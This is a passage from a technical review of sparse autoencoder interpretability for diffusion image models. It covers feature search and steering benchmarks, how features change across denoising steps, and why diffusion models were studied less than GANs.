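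They compared explained variance with two measures of how much of the dictionary is usable. Utilisation is the share of features that activated recently in training. Coverage is the share of a sample of features that activated in at least 64 of 1,000 generated pictures, which is enough to work out what they respond to. These are the results for one type of TopK SAE on Nitro-1-PixArt:

| Layer | Explained variance | Utilisation | Coverage |
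|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9997 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.9864 | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| 14 | 0.9731 | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 0.9616 | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| 26 | 0.9450 | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The SAE with the best reconstruction was almost useless for finding concepts, while the one with the worst reconstruction had the best coverage.

Part of the explanation may be how Xu and colleagues calculate explained variance. They pool the values from all channels before taking the variance, so constant differences between channels count as variance too. Suppose a layer has two channels, one always 10 ± 0.1 and the other always 0 ± 0.1. The pooled variance is about 25.01. An SAE whose constant term is (10, 0) and whose features never activate gives the same output for every image, yet its error variance is 0.01 and its explained variance is 1 − 0.01/25.01 = 0.9996.

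Large constant offsets can also cause dead features by pushing a feature's encoder value far below zero for every input. Xu and colleagues found that starting the SAE's bias at the average activation, which removes the offset, increased utilisation in every comparison. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, it multiplied the number of searchable features by 1.8 to 4.4 and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. TopK SAEs already had over 10,000 searchable features in the layer used for steering, and adding more brought no consistent benefit.

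### Finding a feature from a description

A dictionary of 18,432 features is practical only if users can find the feature they need. RIEBench finds features by comparing two pictures, while captioning requires a language model to describe every feature in advance. Xu and colleagues instead search for features with a text description.

The method first generates 10,000 pictures and records where each feature is most active in each. For every feature, it cuts out the 64 patches with the highest activations and encodes them with SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, places pictures and texts in the same space. The average of these 64 vectors, weighted by activation, represents the feature. Given the query "red dress", the method picks the feature whose average is closest to the query's vector. It then steers with that feature's decoder direction, which is not in SigLIP's space and so could not be matched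 to the text directly.

For "red dress", this search can return a feature for dresses in general. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a contrastive version, which searches with the vector for "red dress" minus the vector for "dress". Radford and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic to add glasses to faces.

To edit the picture, the method changes the activation h inside a segmented region, such as the dress:

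h′ = h + ρ · R · u

Here u is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, R is a typical length for activations in that layer, and ρ is the strength. At ρ = 0.3, the edit is 30% as long as a typical activation. The team tried ten strengths between 0.05 and 1.5 in each case and kept the one with the best score.

The benchmark has 1,000 cases, covering 100 changes in ten contexts each. In half of the cases, the original prompt omits the attribute, and in the other half it contradicts the edit, for example by specifying a green dress. The score is the increase in SigLIP similarity between the region and the query. For comparison, Xu and colleagues generated a picture from a prompt that included the change, then steered with the difference between its activations and those of the original. This dense direction uses information unavailable to a text search. The table shows scores multiplied by 1,000,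 with contrastive search used unless stated otherwise.

| Model | Dense direction | Best SAE | Average of 15 SAEs | Average with direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 (86%) | 30.6 (79%) | 21.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 (78%) | 19.9 (69%) | 17.9 |
| SANA, multi-step | 34.8 | 30.0 (86%) | 28.4 (82%) | 19.8 |

A single feature achieved up to 86% of the dense direction's gain. This is impressive but probably somewhat too high, because SigLIP 2 chooses the feature, selects the best of the ten strengths and scores the result. SigLIP 2 also selects the dense direction's strength, but not the direction itself. Scoring with a different model would make the comparison fairer, and testing a randomly chosen feature would show how much of the gain comes from picking the best of ten strengths. The choice of feature still clearly matters, because contrastive search beat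 direct search in all 45 comparisons.

A separate experiment on removing styles did include a control of this kind. Xu and colleagues chose one feature for each of ten styles, such as Van Gogh or mosaic, and reversed it wherever it was strongly active. A style classifier then judged the results. The suppression score was 53.8% for SANA-Sprint and 44.0% for Nitro-1-PixArt, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% when they used the feature for a different style. They selected these features by comparing pictures with known styles, so the test is evidence that the features have causal effects, but not that the text search works.

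Steering also changed other parts of the picture. For SANA-Sprint, the SAE with the highest score changed the area outside the target region more than the dense direction did (LPIPS of 0.166 versus 0.147). For Nitro-1-PixArt, it changed that area slightly less. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the search selects features by what activates them, while side effects depend on what a feature's decoder direction adds to the network. For example, a feature that responds to red dresses may also change other things when it is used to draw them. Similarly, a GAN unit that matches trees may not be the one that affects them most.

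The effect of a feature can also depend on the prompt. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that a feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They suspect that a feature has no effect in later layers unless it fits what earlier layers have produced. Bau and colleagues found something similar in a GAN, where door units produced doors on buildings but not in the sky. Subtracting features from FLUX.1 was harder than adding them, and removed only small details.

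### Sparse features compared with units

SAEs improve on GAN dissection most clearly by finding features outside a fixed list of objects. Bau and colleagues could label only what their segmentation network recognised, whereas the SAE features found in SDXL Turbo include lighting effects and festive backgrounds. But SAEs postpone the need for outside knowledge more than they remove it, because researchers still tend to add labels later, through the masks in RIEBench, captions from GPT-4o or the text knowledge in SigLIP 2.

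Sparse features are also easier to interpret than neurons, on average. Shabalin and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the pictures that activated it most, then judge whether the description fitted individual pictures. Sparse features generally scored higher than neurons from FLUX.1's feed-forward layers, although several neurons had exceptionally high scores.

They also tested a simpler method called ITDA, which builds its dictionary by adding each activation that the existing entries reconstruct badly. ITDA reconstructed the layer better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size, and its features scored about as well on an automatic measure of interpretability. But by eye, ITDA features mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while SAE features captured objects such as hats and faces. The automatic score evidently doesn't measure this difference, which matters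 to anyone who wants to edit a particular object.

None of these experiments compares sparse features with convolutional units, the kind that Bau and colleagues studied. The neurons in both comparisons come from the feed-forward layers of transformer blocks. SDXL Turbo's U-Net also has convolutional layers, whose units may be easier to interpret. A direct test would dissect those units, train an SAE on the same layer, and measure how much of an object the units and the SAE features can each add or remove.

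Units also have one clear advantage because together they make up the layer's activations, with nothing left out. With ten active features per position, the SAEs for SDXL Turbo explained 73.7% of the variance in down.2.1 but only 58.8% in mid.0. Replacing the real updates with the SAEs' reconstructions visibly changed the pictures. Surkov and colleagues keep this error out of their edits by adding decoder directions to the original activations, but a user still can't use the SAE to find or change anything it failed to capture.

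Allowing more active features reduces reconstruction error but makes each activation harder to explain. With 20 active features, explained variance rose to 78.8% in down.2.1 and 66.5% in mid.0. For RIEBench, Surkov and colleagues used SAEs with 160 active features at every position, which is one for every eight entries in the original vector and too many for a person to inspect one by one.

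## How features change across denoising steps

A diffusion model reuses each layer at every denoising step, so describing a feature may take more than the one label and one insertion value that can be enough for a tree unit in a GAN. The scale of the layer's activations can change between steps, so an edit that is subtle at one step may be overwhelming at another. A direction can also change in meaning. For example, it might mark the rough position of a building at early steps and the texture of bricks at later ones.

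A change of scale alone does little harm to a TopK SAE. If an activation vector doubles in length but keeps its direction, every entry of h also doubles, apart from the constant terms, so the SAE selects the same features at twice the strength. A change of direction is more serious because it can activate different features.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, compared the middle-layer activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 over 50 denoising steps. Activations from the first 10 to 15 steps formed a separate group, while those from the remaining steps differed from one another mainly in scale. So if features change meaning in this layer, they probably do so mostly in the early steps.

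### Separate dictionaries for separate steps

One response is to work at a single denoising step. In *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024) found that changing one sparse feature in h-space at one step produced meaningful changes in the picture, whereas Kwon and colleagues applied their h-space offsets over about half of the process. An edit at one step can last because the altered picture becomes the input to the next step. But the single-step result doesn't show whether the same feature would have the same effect at another step.

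In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) compared steps by training separate SAEs at the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did this for the transformer block in the middle of the U-Net and one block on each side of it. Each SAE has 5,120 features. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 captions and used existing vision models to name and outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if its activation map overlapped the object's mask with an IoU above 0.5.

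These labels can be used to predict where an object will appear before the picture is generated. For a noun in the prompt, such as "church", the method compares the word's vector with the vectors for the features active at each position, and marks the positions where they are similar. On 5,000 new prompts, the middle block's features at the first step predicted the objects' final positions with an average intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.26, even though the network's own estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable at that step. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by the middle step.

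An IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge by itself. Marking the whole picture as the object gives an IoU equal to the object's share of the picture, which is 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it. Tinaz and colleagues could also recover a rough layout from the pass without the prompt, though less accurately. That pass receives only noise at the first step, so some of the accuracy must come from the noise or from where objects usually appear.

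Their interventions are better evidence that the early features matter. To move an object into one quarter of the picture, they added the decoder directions of all features labelled with the object's name in that quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten objects and checked whether the object's centre ended up in the chosen quarter, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. To change the style, they added a single direction for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes at every position. They counted a style edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept by any amount.

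| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that succeeded | Average gain in similarity | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The accompanying text swaps the early and final success rates for style; these figures follow the table in the paper.)

Layout edits thus worked in the early steps, and style edits worked best in the middle ones. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, and those in the final steps changed only small texture details. In one example, a middle-stage edit meant to move a book to the top left instead turned a teacup there into a book and left the original book in place.

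Differences in settings between the stages may explain part of the pattern. The layout edits used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, and the final stage covered half as much of the process as either of the others. Still, the middle-stage edits distorted the picture at a strength of 400, so a stronger edit would probably not have moved the objects cleanly. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early stage needed a high strength because the skip connections and the pass without the prompt let information bypass the edit.

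The features also became more specific over the denoising steps. At the last step, the predicted mask for a church left out its doors and windows, probably because more specific features covered them. On a measure of word similarity, the names for each feature became more alike between the first and last steps (from 0.588 to 0.664), while the names for different features became less alike (from 0.433 to 0.344).

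With separate dictionaries, feature 500 at the first step has no particular relation to feature 500 at the last. To find a "cartoon" or "painting" feature at another step, Tinaz and colleagues looked for the one whose labels were closest in meaning. An early style edit may therefore have failed because the early dictionary had no equivalent feature, rather than because the model cannot set a style so early. The team also used the first step's SAE throughout the early stage, which covers 40% of the process, so their approach still assumes that features keep their meaning during that stage.

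### One dictionary adjusted for the step

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, trained one SAE per layer for all denoising steps and told it which step it was looking at. They worked mainly with PixArt, a text-to-image diffusion transformer with 28 blocks. Before the SAE encodes an activation x from step t, their method adjusts it:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network computes the scale and shift from t. Its initial weights come from the part of the transformer that already adjusts activations according to the step. The adjustment can bring activations from different steps into a similar range, so the SAE doesn't have to use features to describe the difference. For example, if one entry is typically 10 at an early step and 5 at a late one, the scale can double the late value to match.

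Huang and colleagues also tried training on a random sixteenth of the tokens at each layer, to reduce overfitting. The table shows reconstruction with and without each change, averaged over all 28 layers. The validation figures come from 500 new pairs of prompts and pictures. Lower mean squared error (MSE) and higher cosine similarity mean better reconstruction.

| | Training MSE | Training cosine | Validation MSE | Validation cosine |
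|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.0033 | 0.968 | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain SAE, sampled tokens | 0.0025 | 0.970 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | 0.0031 | 0.970 | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, sampled tokens | 0.0025 | 0.972 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

The timing information raised validation cosine similarity from 0.935 to 0.944 without token sampling, but only from 0.962 to 0.964 with it. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore came from sampling tokens, which is unrelated to time. With sampling, however, the timing information also reduced validation MSE by 19%, from 0.0126 to 0.0102. Because MSE depends on a vector's length and cosine similarity does not, this suggests that the adjustment mainly corrects scale, which fits what Yeung and colleagues found in the later steps of Stable Diffusion.

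The SAEs in this experiment may have left little room for timing information to improve them. The dictionary has up to 73,728 features, and the sparsity setting is 5%. If this means that 5% of the features are active at each token, the largest SAE uses about 3,700 at once. With that many active features, an SAE may reconstruct activations from any step fairly well without timing information. This information might matter more with 20 or 50 active features, few enough for a person to inspect.

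The effect on finished pictures was mixed. Huang and colleagues inserted the reconstructed activations into the model and measured FID, which was 7.30 for the unmodified model. In the main comparison, it rose to 7.93 with a plain SAE and to 7.45 with TIDE. At block 27, the plain SAE had the better FID (7.34 against 7.64), but TIDE followed the prompt better on five of six measures. TIDE had a slightly better FID in SDXL (8.38 against 8.44) and FLUX (10.13 against 10.18). These tests measure how much an SAE damages the picture, not whether a feature has the same meaning at different steps.

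### Features that span the whole process

Yeung and colleagues made each feature describe a change across denoising steps. They took the activations at one position in the image from six of the 50 steps, spaced ten steps apart, and joined them into a single vector. Each step contributes 1,280 numbers, and one SAE encodes the resulting 7,680 numbers.

Training on these vectors directly has an obvious problem. Much of what a layer holds at one step is still there at the next, so the SAE spends most of its effort on repeated information. The solution is to predict each activation from the previous one and keep only what the prediction misses:

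rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the rescaled activation at the i-th of the six steps, and Wᵢ and bᵢ define the best linear predictor for that transition. Yeung and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each position in the picture. The remainder rᵢ is the residual. The SAE's input is the first activation followed by the five residuals.

Suppose a layer has one entry, and the predictor multiplies the previous value by 0.9. A window enters the picture at the third step and then fades slightly, giving the values

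0, 0, 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29

The residuals are

0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0

since 0.9 × 10 = 9, 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and so on. A feature trained on the raw values has to reproduce four numbers, while a feature trained on the residuals needs only one, which also marks when the window appeared. Running the predictor forwards from that number recovers the full sequence.

This transformation loses no information, because anyone with the first activation and the residuals can rebuild all the activations. It changes only how training counts errors. If a is the true sequence of activations and â is the reconstructed one, the SAE minimises

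(a − â)ᵀ M (a − â), where M = Lᵀ Σ⁻² L

The matrix L converts a sequence into its first activation and residuals, and Σ contains the typical size of each entry. Without L, this is the loss for an SAE trained on raw sequences. An SAE trained on residuals should therefore be better at describing what is new at each step and worse at reconstructing the activations.

Both predictions held. With 3,840 features, about 50 of them active per sequence, the residual SAE explained 31% of the variance in the residuals, compared with 18% for the SAE trained on raw sequences. It explained 47% of the variance in the raw activations, compared with 58% for the raw-sequence SAE. In the residual SAE, 64% of features had at least 60% of their activity at a single transition, compared with 4% in the raw-sequence SAE. This measure favours the residual SAE because it uses the same linear predictors as the training.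 When Yeung and colleagues measured plain differences between steps instead, the gap narrowed to 59% against 37%.

The main test was whether an SAE's features could show when the prompt had changed during generation. The team took 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, such as one that mentions a cat and one that mentions a tiger, and switched from the first prompt to the second at one of four points. They then compared the features with and without the switch to work out when it had happened. With only the five features that changed most, and no trained classifier, the residual SAE identified the right point in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. The SAE trained on raw sequences was also right in only 25% of cases, because it assigned nearly every switch to the first point.

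The next table compares several designs that have roughly the same number of active features per sequence. Here a trained classifier used the features to identify the switch. The "shared dictionary" is one ordinary SAE that encodes each step separately, after rescaling each step's activations.

| Design | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Variance explained, raw activations | Variance explained, residuals |
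|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual SAE over all steps | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| Raw SAE over all steps | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Separate residual SAE per step | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| Shared dictionary | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

The separate SAEs located the switch best when the classifier could use all their features. Their task was easier because each feature belongs to one step, so a change in a feature reveals the timing. But researchers can't follow a feature from one step to the next, a problem Tinaz and colleagues also faced.

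The residual SAE's lead over the raw one also depends on the size of the dictionary. With all features available, the lead shrank from 19 percentage points with 1,920 features to two points, which is within the margin of error, with 15,360. On a diffusion transformer, Yeung and colleagues switched the object class instead of the prompt and compared their method with an SAE similar to TIDE. With five features, their method was right in 62% of cases and the TIDE-like SAE in 54%, compared with 33% by chance. The two methods did equally well when the classifier could no longer use the overall size of the change.

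The choice of design made little difference for editing pictures. The residual SAE gave the largest effect for a given amount of distortion, but most differences were within the margin of error. The method is therefore most useful for finding out when something enters a picture. It is less useful for identifying what entered, since the five features could not identify the kind of edit.

### Reusing features from one step

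Surkov and colleagues have the best evidence that change across denoising steps may be a smaller problem than it seems. They trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo in one-step mode, then applied them without further training to the same model running in four steps and to the original SDXL running in 20. Explained variance stayed high throughout, even on SDXL, which had not undergone Turbo's distillation. The set of active features settled quickly and then overlapped strongly from one step to the next.

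The features also worked for editing. The team applied "tiger texture" and other features in 25-step SDXL, varying the steps at which they did so. Edits that started later preserved more of the original picture. Features from up.0.1, the "style" block, began to have an effect later than those from down.2.1, the "composition" block. Tinaz and colleagues also found that layout comes before style. An SAE trained on one-step FLUX Schnell also gave features that were usable in four-step Schnell and 25-step FLUX dev.

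It may help that a one-step model's activations must cover both composition and texture in a single pass, while an ordinary diffusion model can add texture in later steps. Surkov and colleagues note that composition comes before material and style across the layers of SDXL Turbo, much as it does across the steps of other models. A dictionary trained on that single pass could therefore contain most of the features that SDXL uses at different steps.

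However, high explained variance is easier to reach with 160 active features at every position, and it shows only that the old directions can still reconstruct the new activations. Each direction may now respond to something different.

The overlap figures compare only neighbouring steps, so they could miss slow changes that add up over several steps. If features at consecutive steps always have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the angle between them is about 11.5 degrees. Eight such changes in the same direction would total about 92 degrees, enough for the steps at either end to have no features in common. Comparing the first step with the last would show whether this happens.

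### Changes in meaning and changes in effect

A feature can depend on the denoising step in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may respond to different things at different steps, which would make a single label wrong. Or it may respond to the same thing throughout, for example dogs, but changing it no longer moves the dogs once the layout is fixed. In the second case the label is still right, and a user only has to choose carefully when to change the feature.

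Most of the strong evidence is for the second kind. In experiments by Tinaz and colleagues, the features in the final stage still predicted well where objects were, but editing could no longer move the objects. The order in which edits take effect in SDXL is also evidence about what the remaining denoising steps can still change.

The evidence that features change meaning is weaker and mostly concerns the early steps, where labels are broader and activations point in different directions from those at later steps. After that, activations seem to change mainly in scale, which rescaling can correct. Change across steps is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain how a layout forms, or who applies an edit without checking which steps it works at. It seems much less serious for someone who wants one dictionary of objects and textures for most of the process. This judgement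 is based on a few layers in a few models.

Researchers could measure how features change across steps directly by training four kinds of SAE on the same layer of the same many-step model: one at a single step, one shared across all steps, one shared but adjusted for the step, and one for each step. All four would need the same number of active features at each step and the same amount of training data. At every step, researchers would then check whether each feature still matches the same objects, and what happens when they change it at a fixed strength relative to the layer's activations. If the shared SAE did nearly as well as the separate ones on both tests, changes across steps would be a minor problem.

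The experiment would also need a control, because Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on identical data differ by chance. The mismatch between SAEs trained on, for example, steps 5 and 40 would have to be clearly larger than the mismatch between two SAEs trained on the same step. Yeung and colleagues come closest to this comparison, but they trained only one SAE of each kind and tested reconstruction, timing and steering rather than whether each feature keeps its meaning.

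## Why diffusion models were studied less than GANs

Huang and colleagues, who built the TIDE autoencoder to cope with changes across denoising steps, also blame those steps for a gap in the research. They write that interpretability research on diffusion models "lags significantly behind that of GANs". Their argument has three parts:

1. Research on the internals of GANs is well ahead of research on the internals of diffusion models.
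2. A diffusion model works at many noise levels, which makes its internals harder to analyse.
3. This difficulty is the main reason for the gap.

They give no experiment or citation for the last claim, and it doesn't follow from the previous one. Diffusion models could be harder to analyse even if researchers neglected them mainly for other reasons.

To support the claim that diffusion models were studied less than GANs, they cite three works on GANs. The 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs as a way to generate pictures, but it does not propose a way to interpret the generator. *EditGAN* identifies the parts of a picture from feature maps, but its purpose is editing. Only *GAN Dissection* is directly about interpretation. The research on latent directions and style channels would have supported the claim much better.

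In 2023, Haas and colleagues made a narrower claim, which covered only research on editing directions in models that run without a prompt, and cited seven works on GANs. Surkov and colleagues called diffusion models underexplored relative to image classifiers and language models, which other researchers had begun to reverse-engineer. They did not compare diffusion models with GANs. They also cited seven studies of the latent space of diffusion models and pointed out that none had trained SAEs. All three claims are impressions of the literature rather than counts of studies.

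### When and where there was a gap

Whether diffusion research lagged depends on the date and the kind of study. The table gives an early example of each kind, with the number of years since GANs appeared in 2014 or since Ho and colleagues published their diffusion recipe in 2020. (The idea of diffusion models is older, and Schaerf describes Ho and colleagues as having reintroduced it.)

| Kind of study | GANs | Diffusion models |
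|---|---|---|
| Adding and combining attributes | 2015 (1 year) | 2022 (2 years) |
| Matching units to objects and ablating them | 2018 (4 years) | No clear equivalent |
| Directions from labels | 2019 (5 years) | 2023 (3 years) |
| Directions from principal components | 2020 (6 years) | 2023 (3 years) |
| Sparse autoencoders on internal activations | Unclear whether anyone has tried | 2024 (4 years) |

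Age alone could account for much of the gap that Haas and colleagues described in 2023, because diffusion models were six years younger than GANs. By the end of 2021, researchers had dissected GAN units, found directions with and without labels, and searched StyleGAN's style channels, while the paper that proposed h-space had not yet appeared. But measured from the start of each line of research, labelled directions and principal components came sooner for diffusion models than for GANs. This doesn't mean that diffusion models are easier to study, because Haas and colleagues could borrow methods that GAN researchers had taken years to develop.

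Single units in diffusion models are still little studied. The "concept neurons" that Liu and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion are weights rather than units, and papers on sparse autoencoders use neurons mainly as a baseline.

Sparse features have been studied more in diffusion models than in GANs. Xu and colleagues cite eight earlier projects, from 2024 to 2026, that used SAEs with diffusion models, including one that removes unwanted concepts. Two of the eight used text or image embeddings instead of the denoiser's activations. Xu and colleagues then trained 150 more SAEs.

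By late 2026, the general claim that diffusion research lags behind GAN research is out of date. It still holds for units, and it holds in part for directions because the most thorough results there come from U-Nets that generate faces without a prompt. The wording in the literature has been slow to change. The TIDE paper by Huang and colleagues includes the sentence about the lag in both an early version, released in 2025, and the version published in 2026. The early version cites three papers that applied SAEs to diffusion models, and the published version cites five.

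### Claims to be first

Several of these papers claim to be the first of their kind, but that doesn't confirm that the field was empty. Surkov and colleagues describe their work as the first investigation of SAEs for interpreting text-to-image diffusion models. This is plausible, but if they were first, it was not by much. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram also trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion in 2024, and Ijishakin and colleagues trained them in h-space the same year.

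Surkov and colleagues go further in their conclusion, claiming that no earlier academic study had given a mechanistic account of what happens inside a modern text-to-image model. That is true only on a narrow definition of "mechanistic". In research from 2023 and 2024, Basu and others traced styles and objects to particular cross-attention blocks, and Huang and colleagues describe this work as mechanistic interpretability of diffusion models.

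Huang and colleagues claim to have done the first systematic study of sparse autoencoders in diffusion transformers. Kim and colleagues had already looked for sparse features in such a transformer in 2024, though they worked mostly on a U-Net, so the claim holds only if their study doesn't count as systematic.

The claims are compatible, because each covers a different type of model or is based on a different standard of thoroughness. They are weak evidence of a lag, since a team can be the first to apply a new method to a new architecture even in a crowded field, and authors have an incentive to describe the gap their paper fills.

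### Noise levels

Early results on h-space suggest that the many noise levels were not the main obstacle, because methods that ignore time worked on diffusion models. Kwon and colleagues could average an offset over the edited steps with little effect on the result, and Haas and colleagues could calculate a direction at one step and apply it at all of them.

Huang and colleagues similarly report that an ordinary SAE already reconstructed the transformer's activations fairly well, even without timing information. Their main complaint was that training converged slowly. Adding timing information sped up convergence and improved reconstruction.

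Diffusion models are harder to interpret because they work at many noise levels, so researchers have to check labels and edits at more than one step. This is a good reason to expect slower progress and less complete results. Surkov and colleagues expect that models with many steps would benefit from methods that trace connections between steps, such as crosscoders, a variant of SAEs that learns one shared set of features for several layers.

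The need for many steps does not explain the timing well, however. Ordinary diffusion models still needed many steps in 2024 and 2025, when the number of studies grew quickly. Either the steps were never the main obstacle, or new methods had made them easier to deal with.

### The lack of an obvious latent code

Haas and colleagues suggest another difficulty, which is that it was still unclear how far diffusion models have a well-defined latent space suited to editing, as GANs do. Schaerf found that no single layer of a diffusion model determines the whole image.

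Studies of latent directions waited until someone proposed a suitable space and then followed quickly, which is what we would expect if the lack of such a space had held research back. Kwon and colleagues proposed h-space in 2022, and in 2023 Haas and colleagues and Park and colleagues both used it to find directions without labels. Haas and colleagues describe Park and colleagues' method as concurrent work. This explanation fits the history of latent directions better than the others do.

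Researchers could have dissected the units of diffusion models as soon as the models were available. Dissection needs only feature maps and a segmentation network, and the convolutional layers of a U-Net have feature maps. Bau and colleagues dissected GANs without having to edit the latent vector z, so the difference between the latent spaces of GANs and diffusion models doesn't explain the shortage of work on diffusion units.

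### Prompts as a substitute for directions

The StyleGAN models that researchers studied took no prompt, so someone who wanted an older face or a different pose had to find the right change to the latent code. A Stable Diffusion user can ask for either in the prompt. Haas and colleagues note that large text-to-image systems had led to a surge of research on editing images with text, and they cite nine examples. They mention the shortage of work on latent directions immediately afterwards, but do not say that the surge caused it.

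If prompts did reduce the demand for directions, interest in directions should have fallen most for edits that a prompt can make and survived for those it can't. The steering benchmark by Xu and colleagues gives some idea of which edits those are. They also regenerated each picture from the same noise with a prompt that included the change, such as "red dress". The table compares this with the dense direction, which adds the difference between the two pictures' activations inside the target region only. "Gain" is the improvement in how well the region matches the description, multiplied by 1,000, and "change elsewhere" is the LPIPS distance outside the region.

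| Model | New prompt: gain | New prompt: change elsewhere | Dense direction: gain | Dense direction: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 | 0.393 | 38.8 | 0.147 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 | 0.290 | 29.0 | 0.060 |
| SANA, multi-step | 39.3 | 0.421 | 34.8 | 0.219 |

The new prompt changed the dress about as well as steering did, or better, even though Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for the dense direction in each case. But it also changed the rest of the picture about two to five times as much as steering did. A new prompt is therefore enough for someone who just wants a picture of a red dress, but making the dress red while keeping the rest of the picture the same requires looking inside the model.

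This makes it plausible that prompts drew attention away from directions. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the benchmark uses recent models and nobody has surveyed why researchers chose their topics. It also applies mainly to research on editing, because a researcher who wants to know how a network draws a dress learns little from a prompt that produces one.

### From U-Nets to transformers

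Huang and colleagues give a separate explanation for transformers. They argue that most existing methods suit convolutional networks and depend on feature maps with a spatial layout, which a diffusion transformer's tokens do not directly provide. The 2025 version of their paper does not include this explanation.

Transformers are somewhat less well studied than U-Nets, partly because they have no narrow middle layer, which leaves methods built around h-space with no obvious layer to work on. But transformers still keep some spatial layout, because a sparse feature's activations over the tokens form a grid. Huang and colleagues, for example, report a feature that locates an eagle's beak.

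The change from U-Nets to transformers may have prolonged the gap in research between diffusion models and GANs, but it can't have started it. Peebles and Xie introduced the diffusion transformer in 2022, and the models that Haas and colleagues called comparatively neglected in 2023 were U-Nets.

The switch from U-Nets to transformers may even have helped researchers apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to diffusion models. Researchers developed modern SAEs on language models, which are also transformers that process tokens. Even in SDXL Turbo, which has a U-Net, Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the transformer blocks. It is unknown whether convolutional layers would have worked as well.

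### The pull of language models

Another possible explanation is that interpretability researchers were busy with language models. Surkov and colleagues draw a contrast with language models that suggests this, but they don't test whether it caused the neglect. If it did, new methods should reach language models before image models of any kind.

The history of SAEs is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise levels delayed the study of diffusion models, at least for this method. Surkov and colleagues credit 2023 work on small language models with making SAEs popular, and say they took their own methods from a toolbox first developed for language models. Researchers first applied SAEs to diffusion models in 2024, the same year Gorton applied them to an image classifier. The method therefore took about as long to spread to a network with a single forward pass as to one with many denoising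 steps.

The focus on language models explains less about the years before 2023. Much of the GAN research on latent directions came from people who wanted to edit pictures and had little reason to switch to language models. They may have switched to editing with prompts instead. No source reports how many researchers worked on each kind of model, so the size of any such shift is a guess.

Interpretability research on language models may have drawn attention away from diffusion models, but it also produced the sparse autoencoder methods that were later applied to them. That work has since gone further than any published research on sparse features in GANs.

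### The cost of a picture

An experiment on a generator may need many thousands of pictures, and a diffusion model runs its computation repeatedly to make each one. According to the model card for AMD's *Nitro-1-PixArt*, the diffusion transformer PixArt-Sigma takes 7.46 seconds to make a picture in 20 steps on an AMD accelerator. Nitro-1-PixArt, which has the same architecture but uses one step, takes 0.53 seconds.

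The next table shows these times multiplied by the number of pictures in three of the experiments described earlier, assuming one accelerator that makes one picture at a time.

| Experiment | Pictures | 20 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating tree units in a GAN | 10,000 | 21 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Finding face directions with InterFaceGAN | 500,000 | 43 days | 3 days |
| Collecting activations to train SAEs on SDXL Turbo | 1,500,000 | 130 days | 9 days |

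A laboratory with dozens of accelerators could manage any of these, but a student with one would notice the extra computation. If limited computing power affected what people studied, researchers with small budgets should have favoured small samples, fast models and methods that avoid generating whole images.

There are signs of all three. Haas and colleagues tested their edits on 100 faces at a time, while Shen and colleagues had used 2,000 for a GAN. Huang and colleagues describe a procedure that adds noise to an existing picture and runs the network once, so collecting an activation takes one pass, however many steps the model would need to generate a picture. Kim and colleagues also used noised photographs.

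This shortcut doesn't work for interventions, since a researcher has to finish the picture to see what an edit did. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, testing 15 SAEs with two search methods, 1,000 cases, ten strengths and three random seeds could require 900,000 pictures for one generator. They still ran the benchmark on the many-step version of SANA and on the two one-step models. This shows that a large study is now possible on a model that needs many steps, though SANA was designed to be efficient and the same experiment may not be practical on every model.

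No source attributes the lag to the computation that diffusion models require. Sauer and colleagues say that slow generation gets in the way of real-time use, but they are not explaining what researchers chose to study. That explanation remains a conjecture, though it has a clear mechanism.

### Why study models that generate in one step?

Two of the most extensive studies of sparse features used diffusion models that, like GANs, turn noise into a picture in a single pass. Surkov and colleagues trained their main SAEs on SDXL Turbo in one-step mode, and Xu and colleagues trained theirs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt.

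They also share part of a GAN's training, because each learned from a discriminator during distillation:

- **SDXL Turbo** had both a discriminator and a teacher model. The paper on a rival method, *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), calls the effect of the teacher's loss minimal, in line with Sauer and colleagues' own tests.
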